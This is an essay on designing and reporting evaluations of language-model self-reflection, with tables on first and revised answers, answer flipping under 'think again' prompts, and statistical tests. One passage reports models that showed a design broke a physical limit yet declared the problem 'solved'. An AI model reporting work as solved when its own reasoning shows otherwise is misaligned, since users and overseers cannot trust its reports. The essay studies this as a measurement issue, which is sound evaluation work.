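*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites work by METR in which performance on certain agentic tasks differed much more between elicitation methods than between model versions. It argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up if it leaves out the elicitation method. The same applies to a score after self-reflection unless the tester publishes the review prompt.

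The safety argument also doesn't apply to most users. An attacker can try many prompts and can often tell when one works, because the program runs or the password opens the account. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule usually gets one answer and has no easy way to tell if it is wrong.

### What people gain from a second look

A fair comparison between people and models requires the same conditions for both. Firestone's rules include placing human limits on machines and machine limits on humans. In one experiment, people had to label patterns of visual noise using only the labels available to an image-recognition program. They agreed with the program's odd-looking choices more often than chance. By the same reasoning, if a model gets a second look and a cue about trick questions, the people it is compared with should get them too. Otherwise, the model's score reflects help that the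 people didn't get.

Tao and colleagues gave people and models the same two passes with the same instructions. The table shows accuracy on MalAlgoQA, where the task is to match a line of reasoning to a given answer.

| | First pass | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Three best people | 90.1% | 92.0% |
| Vote among people | 90.3% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% |
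| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Vote among the five models | 85.1% | 88.9% |

With a second look, the average person gained five points, while GPT-4o and Claude each lost more than one. This widened the average person's lead over GPT-4o from 2.9 points to 9.3. The lead would have been 7.9 points if only the people had received a second look, and 4.3 if only GPT-4o had. Who gets a second look therefore changes the result by more than many published differences between models.

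People also improved on the other two tasks. On questions about the timing of events, the average person's score rose from 38.2% to 40.0%. On film reviews, where reflection made every model's guesses worse, the average person's squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. People started further off than the models, and after their review they were about level with the worst model's first guesses. Tao and colleagues report that people changed their answers less often than the models did, but that a larger share of people's changes helped.

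These results are weak evidence about people in general. Each task had about 10 to 15 participants, all non-expert crowdworkers in India. People who work quickly through hundreds of odd questions may make more careless mistakes than a motivated exam candidate, which would give them more to correct on a second look. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people tire over many trials and algorithms don't, which could have the opposite effect.

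The prompt described the earlier answer as another annotator's, which may also have mattered, and some people were in fact reviewing someone else's work. Another person's answer is new information, so any gain from those reviews isn't intrinsic self-correction. The people also had no regeneration control, and they may have done better the second time partly because they had got used to an unfamiliar task.

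The average person's five-point gain is a better measure of what a second look adds than the 7.3-point rise in the vote among people. A vote can improve even when most of the voters don't. Four of the five models did slightly worse after their review, yet the vote among the models rose by 3.8 points. The people's second-pass answers also included reviews of other people's work, which roughly doubled the number of answers per question. If the vote counted all of these, part of its rise may come from the larger number of answers.

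### Recording the first answer and the considered one

Psychologists who study reasoning can avoid choosing between a first answer and a considered one by recording both. In the two-response method, a standard technique, each participant answers every question twice. The instructions in *Reasoning about climate change* tell people to respond at first with "the very first answer that comes to mind". They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like.

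Telling people to answer quickly doesn't guarantee that they will, so researchers also make careful thought harder. In *Adieu Bias*, participants had three seconds to give their first answer while remembering the positions of four dots in a three-by-three grid. The right deadline isn't settled. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* used six seconds in one study, then repeated it with 5.5 seconds and a harder pattern to leave less room for deliberation.

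Recording people's first answers as well as their considered ones has changed how psychologists explain good answers. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that most of the people who gave the analytical answer after rethinking had already given it the first time. This challenges an older theory that intuition supplies the tempting answer, such as 10 cents for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem, and slow thought then corrects it. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* also describes studies in which people under time pressure accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones. If researchers had recorded only the considered answers, they would have credited slow thinking with many answers that people had reached almost at once.

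If a benchmark scores only the revised answers and a model gets 85%, a reader may credit self-reflection with answers that were already right in the draft. If the tester also saves the drafts, they can calculate how often reflection corrects a wrong answer (the recovery rate) and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one (the harm rate). This requires no extra generation, because the model has already written the drafts.

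The parallel is inexact because psychologists prevent careful thought in the first response, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its first answer. That answer is closer to a person's considered answer than to an intuition. A model with reasoning switched off would be closer to a person with a three-second deadline.

### Two models that both score 85%

Here are two invented models on a test of 1,000 questions. Both score 85% after a review.

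| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 840 | 650 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 15 | 220 |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 | 20 |
| Right after review | 850 | 850 |

Someone who acts on first answers would get 160 wrong answers from Model A and 350 from Model B. A company that reviews every answer before sending it might reasonably have no preference. But with Model A it could drop the review, which would lose one point of accuracy and save the cost of the extra calls.

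Model B's score also depends far more on the details of the review. If a change in wording or a different kind of question halved both models' recovery rates and left their harm rates unchanged, Model A's score would fall from 85% to about 84%, and Model B's would fall from 85% to 74%. Recovery rates do vary this much between tasks, so Model B's 85% predicts its performance on other tasks less reliably.

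This comparison can favour either model. Model B fixed 63% of its errors and Model A fixed 9%, so a developer choosing a model for a product with a built-in review might prefer Model B, especially if the product's questions resemble those in the test. The final score doesn't show Model B's ability to correct itself or its weak first pass.

### How often is the first answer right?

First-pass accuracy from a single run is also incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the model gets the same questions right each time. A model could average 70% by always answering the same 70% of questions correctly, or by having a 70% chance on every question.

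In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School measured this by asking each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times. They used three standards for passing a question. The strictest requires 100 right answers out of 100, for work in which no error is tolerable. The middle one requires at least 90, an error rate one might accept from a human worker. The loosest requires at least 51, for systems that ask several times and take the majority answer. The table gives the share of questions each model passed, calculated from the published differences.

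| Right answers needed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30% | 30% |
| At least 90 | 36% | 33% |
| At least 51 | 47% | 39% |

GPT-4o scores 47% if it has to answer a question correctly most of the time, and 30% if it has to be right every time. The gap is the roughly 17% of questions that it answered correctly on most attempts but not all, even at temperature 0. A person who asked one of those questions once could easily get a wrong answer, although the model usually answers it correctly.

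The 30% score under the strictest standard is evidence of a good deal more knowledge than Meincke and colleagues' comparison with random guessing suggests. They conclude that neither model did significantly better than guessing, which would get 25% of four-option questions right. But the standard requires 100 correct answers in a row, and a guesser who picked afresh each time would have practically no chance of doing that on even one question. Only a guesser who picked one option per question and then repeated it would pass 25% of them. Still, 30% is a low score for anyone who needs dependable answers.

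Small changes to the prompt affected consistency more than scores under the majority standard. Removing the instruction to give the answer in a fixed format lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o always got right by about nine percentage points, but lowered the share it usually got right by only one or two. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" made no clear difference to GPT-4o's overall results, but it raised the success rate on individual questions by as much as 63 points or lowered it by as much as 61.

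More reasoning can raise a model's average score while making it less consistent. In a second report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), the same team asked each question 25 times. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step raised their average scores, although GPT-4o mini's gain may have been noise. But the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro always got right fell by 17.2 points. The team suggests that the extra text gives a model more chances to go wrong on questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

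A review could raise a model's average score while making it less reliable on questions it already gets right. Suppose each right answer has a 5% chance of being changed to a wrong one during review. If the model's drafts always answer a question correctly, the chance that its reviewed answers are correct in all of 100 runs is less than 1%.

The models in these two reports date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones are inconsistent too. Tang measured both average accuracy and the share of questions right in every run on *BrainBench*, the set of 100 brainteasers mentioned earlier, with no prompt except the question:

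| Model | Average accuracy | Right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored nearly four points higher than GPT-5.4 on average accuracy but five points lower on consistency. With only 100 questions, both differences could be due to chance. Across all eight models, the share of questions answered correctly in every run was 10.3 points below average accuracy.

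The number of runs is unclear. Tang describes ten runs per question but reports 300 answers per model, which means three runs of 100 questions. More runs make the standard stricter. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly has a 73% chance of being right in all three runs, but only a 35% chance of being right in all ten. With ten runs, the consistency figures would probably have been lower.

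### When the second answer is worse

A model can give the same answer on nearly every run and still change it when asked to check it. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked three models for brief answers to 187 yes-or-no questions about whether one thing caused another and 250 questions about whether an argument was valid. They then told the models, "Please think again carefully".

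| Model | Causes, first → second | Arguments, first → second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% → 66% | 62% → 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70% → 60% | 66% → 45% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 68% → 45% | 68% → 33% |

Four of the six scores fell by ten points or more, and three ended below the 50% expected from guessing. Mistral changed 98% of its right answers about arguments and 99% of its wrong ones. There were only two options, so these changes almost exactly reversed its results. Its 99% recovery rate would look excellent if reported alone, but it came from switching nearly every answer, right or wrong.

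When asked to think again, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 98% of its wrong answers about arguments, but it also changed 83% of its right answers. A user who said "think again" only after wrong answers would never see the right answers change, and would conclude that the model was excellent at correcting itself. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up clues from its handler.

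These changes far exceeded the ordinary variation between runs. At the study's temperature of 0, separate runs gave different answers to only about 1% of the questions, but GPT-4 Turbo changed 88% of its answers about arguments when asked to think again. When asked for a confidence score, it had given 100% for every one of those answers. Consistency across repeated runs is therefore only one kind of reliability, and a model that has it may still change its answers when a user challenges it.

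The wording of the request had a large effect. On the questions about causes, Mistral changed 87% of its answers after the plain request. It changed 71% when the prompt explained that users always ask for a double check, and 1% when that same prompt came after a request to state its confidence. A score after self-reflection could therefore mostly measure how a model reacts to the wording of the request.

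More reasoning before the first answer also helped in some cases. When GPT-4 Turbo planned its reasoning and followed the plan, a second look raised its score on causes from 71% to 76%, but still lowered its score on arguments from 74% to 57%. The three models date from 2024, and the much lower harm rate of GPT-6 Astra in the design test suggests that at least some newer models are far less likely to abandon right answers.

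GPT-4 Turbo's second answer about causes was right 89% of the time when it matched the first, but only 42% of the time when it differed. A user could still have treated a change of answer as a sign of doubt, without accepting the new answer.

### Errors over ten steps

First-pass reliability matters most when a model does a long task and nobody reviews the steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, and every step has to be right, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed is:

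0.95¹⁰ = 59.9%

A model that looks nearly perfect on single questions would then fail four tasks in ten. At 99% per step, all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time. The two invented models tied at 85% after review. Without review, Model A starts at 84% and would get all ten steps right 17% of the time, while Model B starts at 65% and would do so about 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one. Real errors tend to cluster on hard tasks, so the overall success rate is higher than the calculated one. If the model is always right on half the tasks and 90% accurate per step on the other half, it averages 95% per step and completes 67% of the tasks. An agent that runs its own code may also discover an early mistake when the program crashes.

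A review after every step helps only if it raises the accuracy of each step. At 95% accuracy per step, a model has a 60% chance of completing all ten steps. A review that raised accuracy to 97% would increase that chance to 74%. With the rates used earlier, a 40% recovery rate and a 5% harm rate, the review would lower accuracy per step to 92.25% and the chance of completing all ten steps to 45%.

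## How should an evaluation with a self-reflection step be designed and reported?

A tester who adds a self-reflection step should score both the first and the revised answer to every question, and compare the step with a second attempt in which the model isn't asked to reflect. Scoring both answers shows how much the results changed, and the comparison helps show whether reflection itself made the difference. Some published tests have left out one or both of these measures, and a few used designs in which the score was almost certain to rise.

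### Gains that come from the design

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and retried only the ones that each model got wrong. In a plain retry, the model learned only that it had been wrong. In the other versions, it first saw the correct answer and wrote notes for itself, such as an explanation of its error or a worked solution. Software blanked out the answer options in these notes, and the model then used them to answer again. Renze and Guven added the newly correct answers to the first-pass score. The results for GPT-4 were:

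| What GPT-4 had when it tried again | Final score | Share of its 214 errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 78.6% | – |
| Word that it had been wrong (plain retry) | 82.7% | 19% |
| Keywords describing the error | 83.2% | 21% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 25% |
| Instructions for solving the problem | 84.9% | 29% |
| Explanation of the error | 87.6% | 42% |
| Worked solution | 92.5% | 65% |
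| All of these together | 93.2% | 68% |
| All of these, with the answers left in | 97.1% | 86% |

None of these scores could have fallen below 78.6%, because GPT-4 never had to reconsider the 786 answers it got right. The plain retry fixed 41 errors, but the gain would have disappeared if the same request had also made 41 of the right answers (5.2%) wrong. Having the model review every answer would fix this problem. A tester who can't do that can have it review a random sample of the right answers and estimate the losses from the sample.

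The largest gains also depended on the answer key. Notes with the correct option blanked out can still reveal it if they include the working that leads to it, and Renze and Guven acknowledge that some of the notes gave this kind of indirect guidance. Their plain retry is a useful control because it used no notes. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the notes hardly mattered unless they contained the answers. It scored 81.3% after a plain retry and between 80.4% and 82.4% with the different kinds of blanked-out notes.

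Even a plain retry reveals something, because on a multiple-choice test a wrong answer eliminates an option. If a model gets 70% of four-choice questions right and then guesses blindly among the other three options wherever it was wrong, its expected score becomes:

0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 80%

Another round of the same guessing would bring it to 90%, and a third to 100%. If A is first-pass accuracy and each question has m options, then:

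expected accuracy after k rounds = A + (1 − A) × k/(m − 1)

Huang and colleagues used this calculation to test earlier claims about CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. Two rounds of blind guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9% and GPT-4's to 91.0%. With their own critiques and the answer key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, slightly better than guessing, and GPT-4 reached 85.5%, which was worse.

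The same check greatly weakens Renze and Guven's statement that every type of reflection improved every model. The law and algebra tests they used normally have five options per question, and the others have four. If GPT-4 had eliminated its wrong answer on each question it missed and guessed blindly among the remaining options, it would have scored about 84.7%. Plain retry, keywords and general advice all scored below this, and instructions about matched it. These overall scores hide real differences between subjects. For example, plain retry fixed nine of GPT-4's ten errors in SAT mathematics, far more than guessing would.

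A weak first prompt can produce a gain from self-correction even without any help from the answer key. One task in *Self-Refine* required a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, such as "dog" or "throw". The original prompt didn't state this requirement clearly, but in the feedback stage the model looked for missing concepts. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts". GPT-3.5's first answers then covered significantly more concepts than the published answers did after self-correction. Self-correcting these new first answers lowered coverage.

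Kamoi and colleagues found other cases in their survey. Some studies of harmful text asked the model to remove harmful content during the review but had never told it to avoid such content in the draft. For some tasks in *Self-Refine*, the worked examples in the first prompt had wrong labels, while the later prompts had suitable ones. Kamoi and colleagues recommend starting from the "best-possible initial responses", which means giving the first pass all the information and tools that the reviewer will have. If the reviewer can search the web, the model should be able to search before it drafts. They make an exception for running code, since a model can't easily run a program before writing it.

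The first prompt should also get as much development work as the review prompt. A tester who tries twenty review prompts and keeps the best has used the scores as feedback, and Huang and colleagues argue that this is no longer intrinsic self-correction. The same search might have found a better first prompt, which would make the second call unnecessary. The tester should therefore choose both prompts on a separate set of questions. This applies to negative results too, because a failed review with a carelessly written prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

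The first prompt should use the same answer format as the review and allow enough tokens to finish, so that unreadable or unfinished first answers don't create false gains. Unreadable answers should count as wrong in the main score, but the tester should report how many there were at each stage, because a large number is a reason to distrust the result. In one of Zhang's GSM8K runs, 664 of Qwen2.5-32B's 1,319 review replies were failed changes. The model's score after review was 37.1% under the normal rule for choosing the answer, and 0.0% when the software scored the answer it extracted from the second reply.

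A tester can check the scoring software before running any model. Mirzaei wrote six artificial replies to every GSM8K and MATH-500 question, each giving the correct answer in a slightly different format, such as with extra spaces or a final full stop. His scorer marked them all correct. He also saved the full text of every real reply, so anyone who disagrees with the scoring rule can apply another without running the models again.

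Finally, if a stronger model writes the critique, the evaluation should also report that model's score when it answers the questions alone. If a model scores 60% alone and 80% with a critic that scores 90% alone, the critic probably supplied much of the improvement, and asking the critic directly would be simpler.

### The runs to compare

The complete design starts with the best available first prompt. The tester saves and scores every first answer, then gives the same saved answers to each kind of review. Zhang used the same first answers to compare five review prompts, so chance differences in those answers couldn't give one prompt an advantage.

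| Run | What the model receives | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | The original prompt again, in a fresh conversation | First pass | How many answers change by chance |
| Neutral second look | The question, its first answer and a request to answer again | Regeneration | The effect of seeing the draft |
| General check | The same, with a request to look for mistakes | Neutral second look | The effect of asking the model to reflect |
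| Trick-question cue | The same as the general check, with a warning that the question may be a trick | General check | The effect of the warning |
| Early cue | The original prompt with the warning added | Trick-question cue | Whether the warning needs a second pass to work |
| Majority voting | The original prompt, several times | General check | Whether reflection is a good use of the computation |

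Each comparison should change as little as possible, so the neutral look, the general check and the cue should all repeat the question, allow the same number of tokens and ask for the same answer format. If the general check uses a separate call for the critique, the neutral look needs an extra call too, perhaps one that asks the model to restate its solution. Otherwise the general check would also benefit from more computation.

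The neutral request shouldn't suggest that the draft is wrong or that the model should keep it. One possible wording is "Here is the question again, with an earlier answer that may be right or wrong. Please answer the question." This doesn't tell the model to search for errors, but it is not a perfect control because it still gives the model a reason to look at the draft.

The early cue is necessary because the first prompt could also have warned about tricks. If the warning raises the score as much in the first prompt as in the review, the tester can get the same benefit with one call.

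To compare a self-reflection step fairly with majority voting, the tester needs to count all the tokens the step generates, including critiques and any hidden reasoning. Mirzaei found that three rounds of Self-Refine with Qwen2.5-7B generated an average of 2,627 tokens per MATH-500 question, compared with 536 for a single sampled answer. The fair comparison was therefore with a majority vote among about five answers, which scored 73.0%, while Self-Refine scored 66.7%.

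An evaluation should also report input tokens, because a model reviewing a draft has to read it again. When one of Mirzaei's models chose the best of its eight answers, it scored 14.1 points lower than voting if only generated tokens were counted, and 16.8 points lower if input tokens were counted too. Temperature can also distort the comparison, since voting needs some randomness and testers often run reviews at temperature 0. Scoring a single answer at the voting temperature shows the effect of temperature alone.

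In Inspect, a small custom solver can store the first answer's score. According to the UK AI Security Institute's guide, Inspect combines scores set by a solver with those from the normal scorer, so the log can include both the first and final results.

### Trick questions with plain versions

Each trick question should have a closely matched plain version. In the snail puzzle, for example, a 3-metre well makes the trick version and a 10-metre well the plain one. The tester uses the same prompts with both versions and scores the two versions separately. If a cue raises the score on trick questions but lowers it on plain ones, the signal-detection measure d′ can show whether the model has become better at telling the two apart or just more likely to treat any question as a trick.

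A recent engineering test illustrates why the plain versions matter. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about loaded steel beams and spinning turbine disks. Some problems were impossible because the beam would collapse or the disk would burst. Others, from the same problem generator, stayed within the physical limit. The prompt didn't warn that any problem might be impossible.

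GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna each rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, so a test of only impossible beams would have ranked them equal. But Luna rejected 18 of the 38 valid beam and disk problems, while Sol rejected none. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 38 impossible problems and none of the valid ones, so a model can avoid both kinds of error.

The two versions must not differ in an obvious way unrelated to the trick. Yang and Wang checked whether the stated load or speed was enough to identify the impossible problems. Their measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.48 to 0.57 for the new problems, but 0.94 to 1.00 for the 30 pairs in their earlier study. A model could have done very well on those earlier pairs by rejecting problems with large numbers.

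A follow-up also controlled for the effect of extra text. Some prompts included a reference sheet that stated the physical limit and whether the load or speed exceeded it, while others included a neutral formatting note with the same number of words. A tester can control for the length of a trick-question cue in the same way, by adding an equally long but uninformative sentence to the general check.

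Evaluations should score the critique separately from the final answer. Claude Opus 5 accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it calculated the limits precisely when asked for them separately. When the follow-up asked only whether a load or speed was possible, the model rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 valid ones. Yang and Wang examined 74 accepted answers from three models. In 27 of them, the reply stated or showed that the problem broke the limit but still reported it as "solved". A tester who read only the final answer would conclude that the model had failed to detect the broken limit. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the accuracy of the feedback directly.

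Missing answers can distort these figures too. Gemini 4 Argon rejected three impossible beams, accepted two and gave no answer for the other 15, mostly because it ran out of time. Yang and Wang counted the missing answers as failures, which gives a rejection rate of 15%. Excluding them would have given 60%. Neither figure is satisfactory alone, so a report should give the number of missing answers alongside the score.

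### How many runs?

The score from a single run reflects both the effect of the review and luck. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. Averaging five runs reduces this to about 0.9 points. The variation will be smaller if the model is nearly certain to get some questions right and others wrong.

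Repeated first passes also save work elsewhere in the design, because each first answer serves as a regeneration of the others and the five together can supply a majority vote. If each review takes one call, five runs of the complete design need 25 calls per question, or 12,500 for 500 questions: five first passes, five of each of the three kinds of review, and five with the early cue. The majority vote may need more answers if a review uses as much compute as six or more answers.

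The tester should repeat both the first pass and the correction stage. In *LUCID* (2026), the task was to judge whether each of 1,000 steps in mathematical solutions was sound. Four runs of the correction stage raised accuracy from 79.0% to between 84.9% and 85.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. This is good evidence that the gain didn't come from one lucky set of revisions. But all four runs have the same first-pass score, so the small spread doesn't show how much the first answers would vary.

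The same experiment shows how accuracy can mislead on an unbalanced test. Only 84 of the 1,000 steps were unsound, so a program that called every step sound would have scored 91.6%, more than the model did after correction. In the main run, correction reduced the number of sound steps the model wrongly rejected from 144 to 76. The published totals imply that the model still caught only about 17 of the 84 unsound steps. The gain came from fewer false alarms, which would be of little use to a tester mainly interested in finding errors.

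### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose a tester asks a model 500 questions. The model gets 350 right on the first pass, 375 after a neutral second look and 390 after a request to reflect. The request to reflect raised accuracy from 70% to 78%, but the neutral second look alone raised it to 75%.

McNemar's test suits this comparison because both scores come from the same questions. It ignores questions with the same result in both runs, since they can't show which run was better. Among the others, call the number that only the new run got right the gains, b, and the number that only the old run got right the losses, c. If the two runs were equally good, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is:

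(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. This means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if neither run were really better. For the example:

| Comparison | Gains | Losses | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral look against first pass | 50 | 25 | 8.33 | 0.004 |
| Reflection against first pass | 60 | 20 | 20.00 | below 0.001 |
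| Reflection against neutral look | 40 | 25 | 3.46 | about 0.06 |

The procedure as a whole clearly improved the score, producing 40 more right answers than the first pass. A neutral second look produced 25 more, and the difference of 15 could reasonably be chance, so the data don't show a benefit specific to reflection. A report that compared reflection only with the first pass would attribute all 40 to reflection.

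Only the direct comparison in the last row tests whether reflection is better than a neutral look. A smaller p-value for reflection against the first pass does not show that it is.

A p-value of 0.06 doesn't show that reflection adds nothing either. The estimated benefit over the neutral look is three points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 6.1. If the true benefit is three points and the share of answers that differ stays the same, a tester would need about 1,130 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Mirzaei calculated that a test with 150 questions could typically detect only larger differences, of five or six points.

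Different versions of McNemar's test give slightly different results. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in model responses, uses one that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. For the last row of the table, this lowers the statistic to 3.02 and raises the p-value to 0.08. An exact calculation also gives 0.08, and a compromise called the mid-p test gives 0.06.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the main versions of the test and found the exact one too cautious. They recommend the mid-p test as a compromise between the exact test and the simple formula, which can give false positives slightly too often. The choice doesn't matter here, but it could if the simple formula gave a p-value of 0.045, so the tester should choose a version before seeing the results.

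No version of McNemar's test can correct for a design that rules out losses. Renze and Guven used the test and found p < 0.001 for every model and type of reflection, but they retried only wrong answers, so c, the number of right answers that became wrong, was always zero. With the version of the formula that matches their published figures, 13 new right answers would have been enough for that result. GPT-4 had 214 wrong answers to retry, and blind guessing would have fixed far more than 13 of them.

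The test also treats each question as separate evidence, but five runs on 500 questions don't amount to 2,500 separate questions, because a question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the next. The tester can instead average each question's results over the five runs and then use a bootstrap, as Mirzaei did for his comparisons. The tester draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two methods. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives the 95% confidence interval. If trick questions have plain versions, the tester should draw each pair together.

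Making several comparisons raises the probability that at least one will be significant by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by setting a stricter limit for the smallest p-value. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its limit. In the example, the two comparisons with the first pass remain significant, and the direct comparison is still not significant.

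The tester should write down the main comparison and the rule for judging it before running the models. Yang and Wang fixed their decision rule for the follow-up experiment before the first call and recorded digital fingerprints of their files so that later changes could be detected. They reported that the results didn't meet the rule. Without a fixed rule, a tester could probably have found a more impressive result by choosing among six runs, two kinds of question and several versions of a test.

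### What to report

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Main question | The comparison and decision rule chosen in advance |
| Set-up | Exact prompts, model version, reasoning effort, temperature, token limits and who wrote the critique |
| Information | Anything taken from the answer key, and which answers the model reviewed |
| First pass | Accuracy on every question, average over runs, and share right in every run |
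| Second pass | Accuracy, with the number of gains and losses against the first pass |
| Controls | Scores for regeneration, a neutral second look and majority voting at equal cost |
| Cue | Results with and without it, separately for trick and plain questions |
| Unusable answers | Number missing, cut off or unreadable at each stage |
| Cost | Average input and output tokens per question for each run |
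| Uncertainty | Numbers of questions and runs, 95% intervals, version of the test and any correction |
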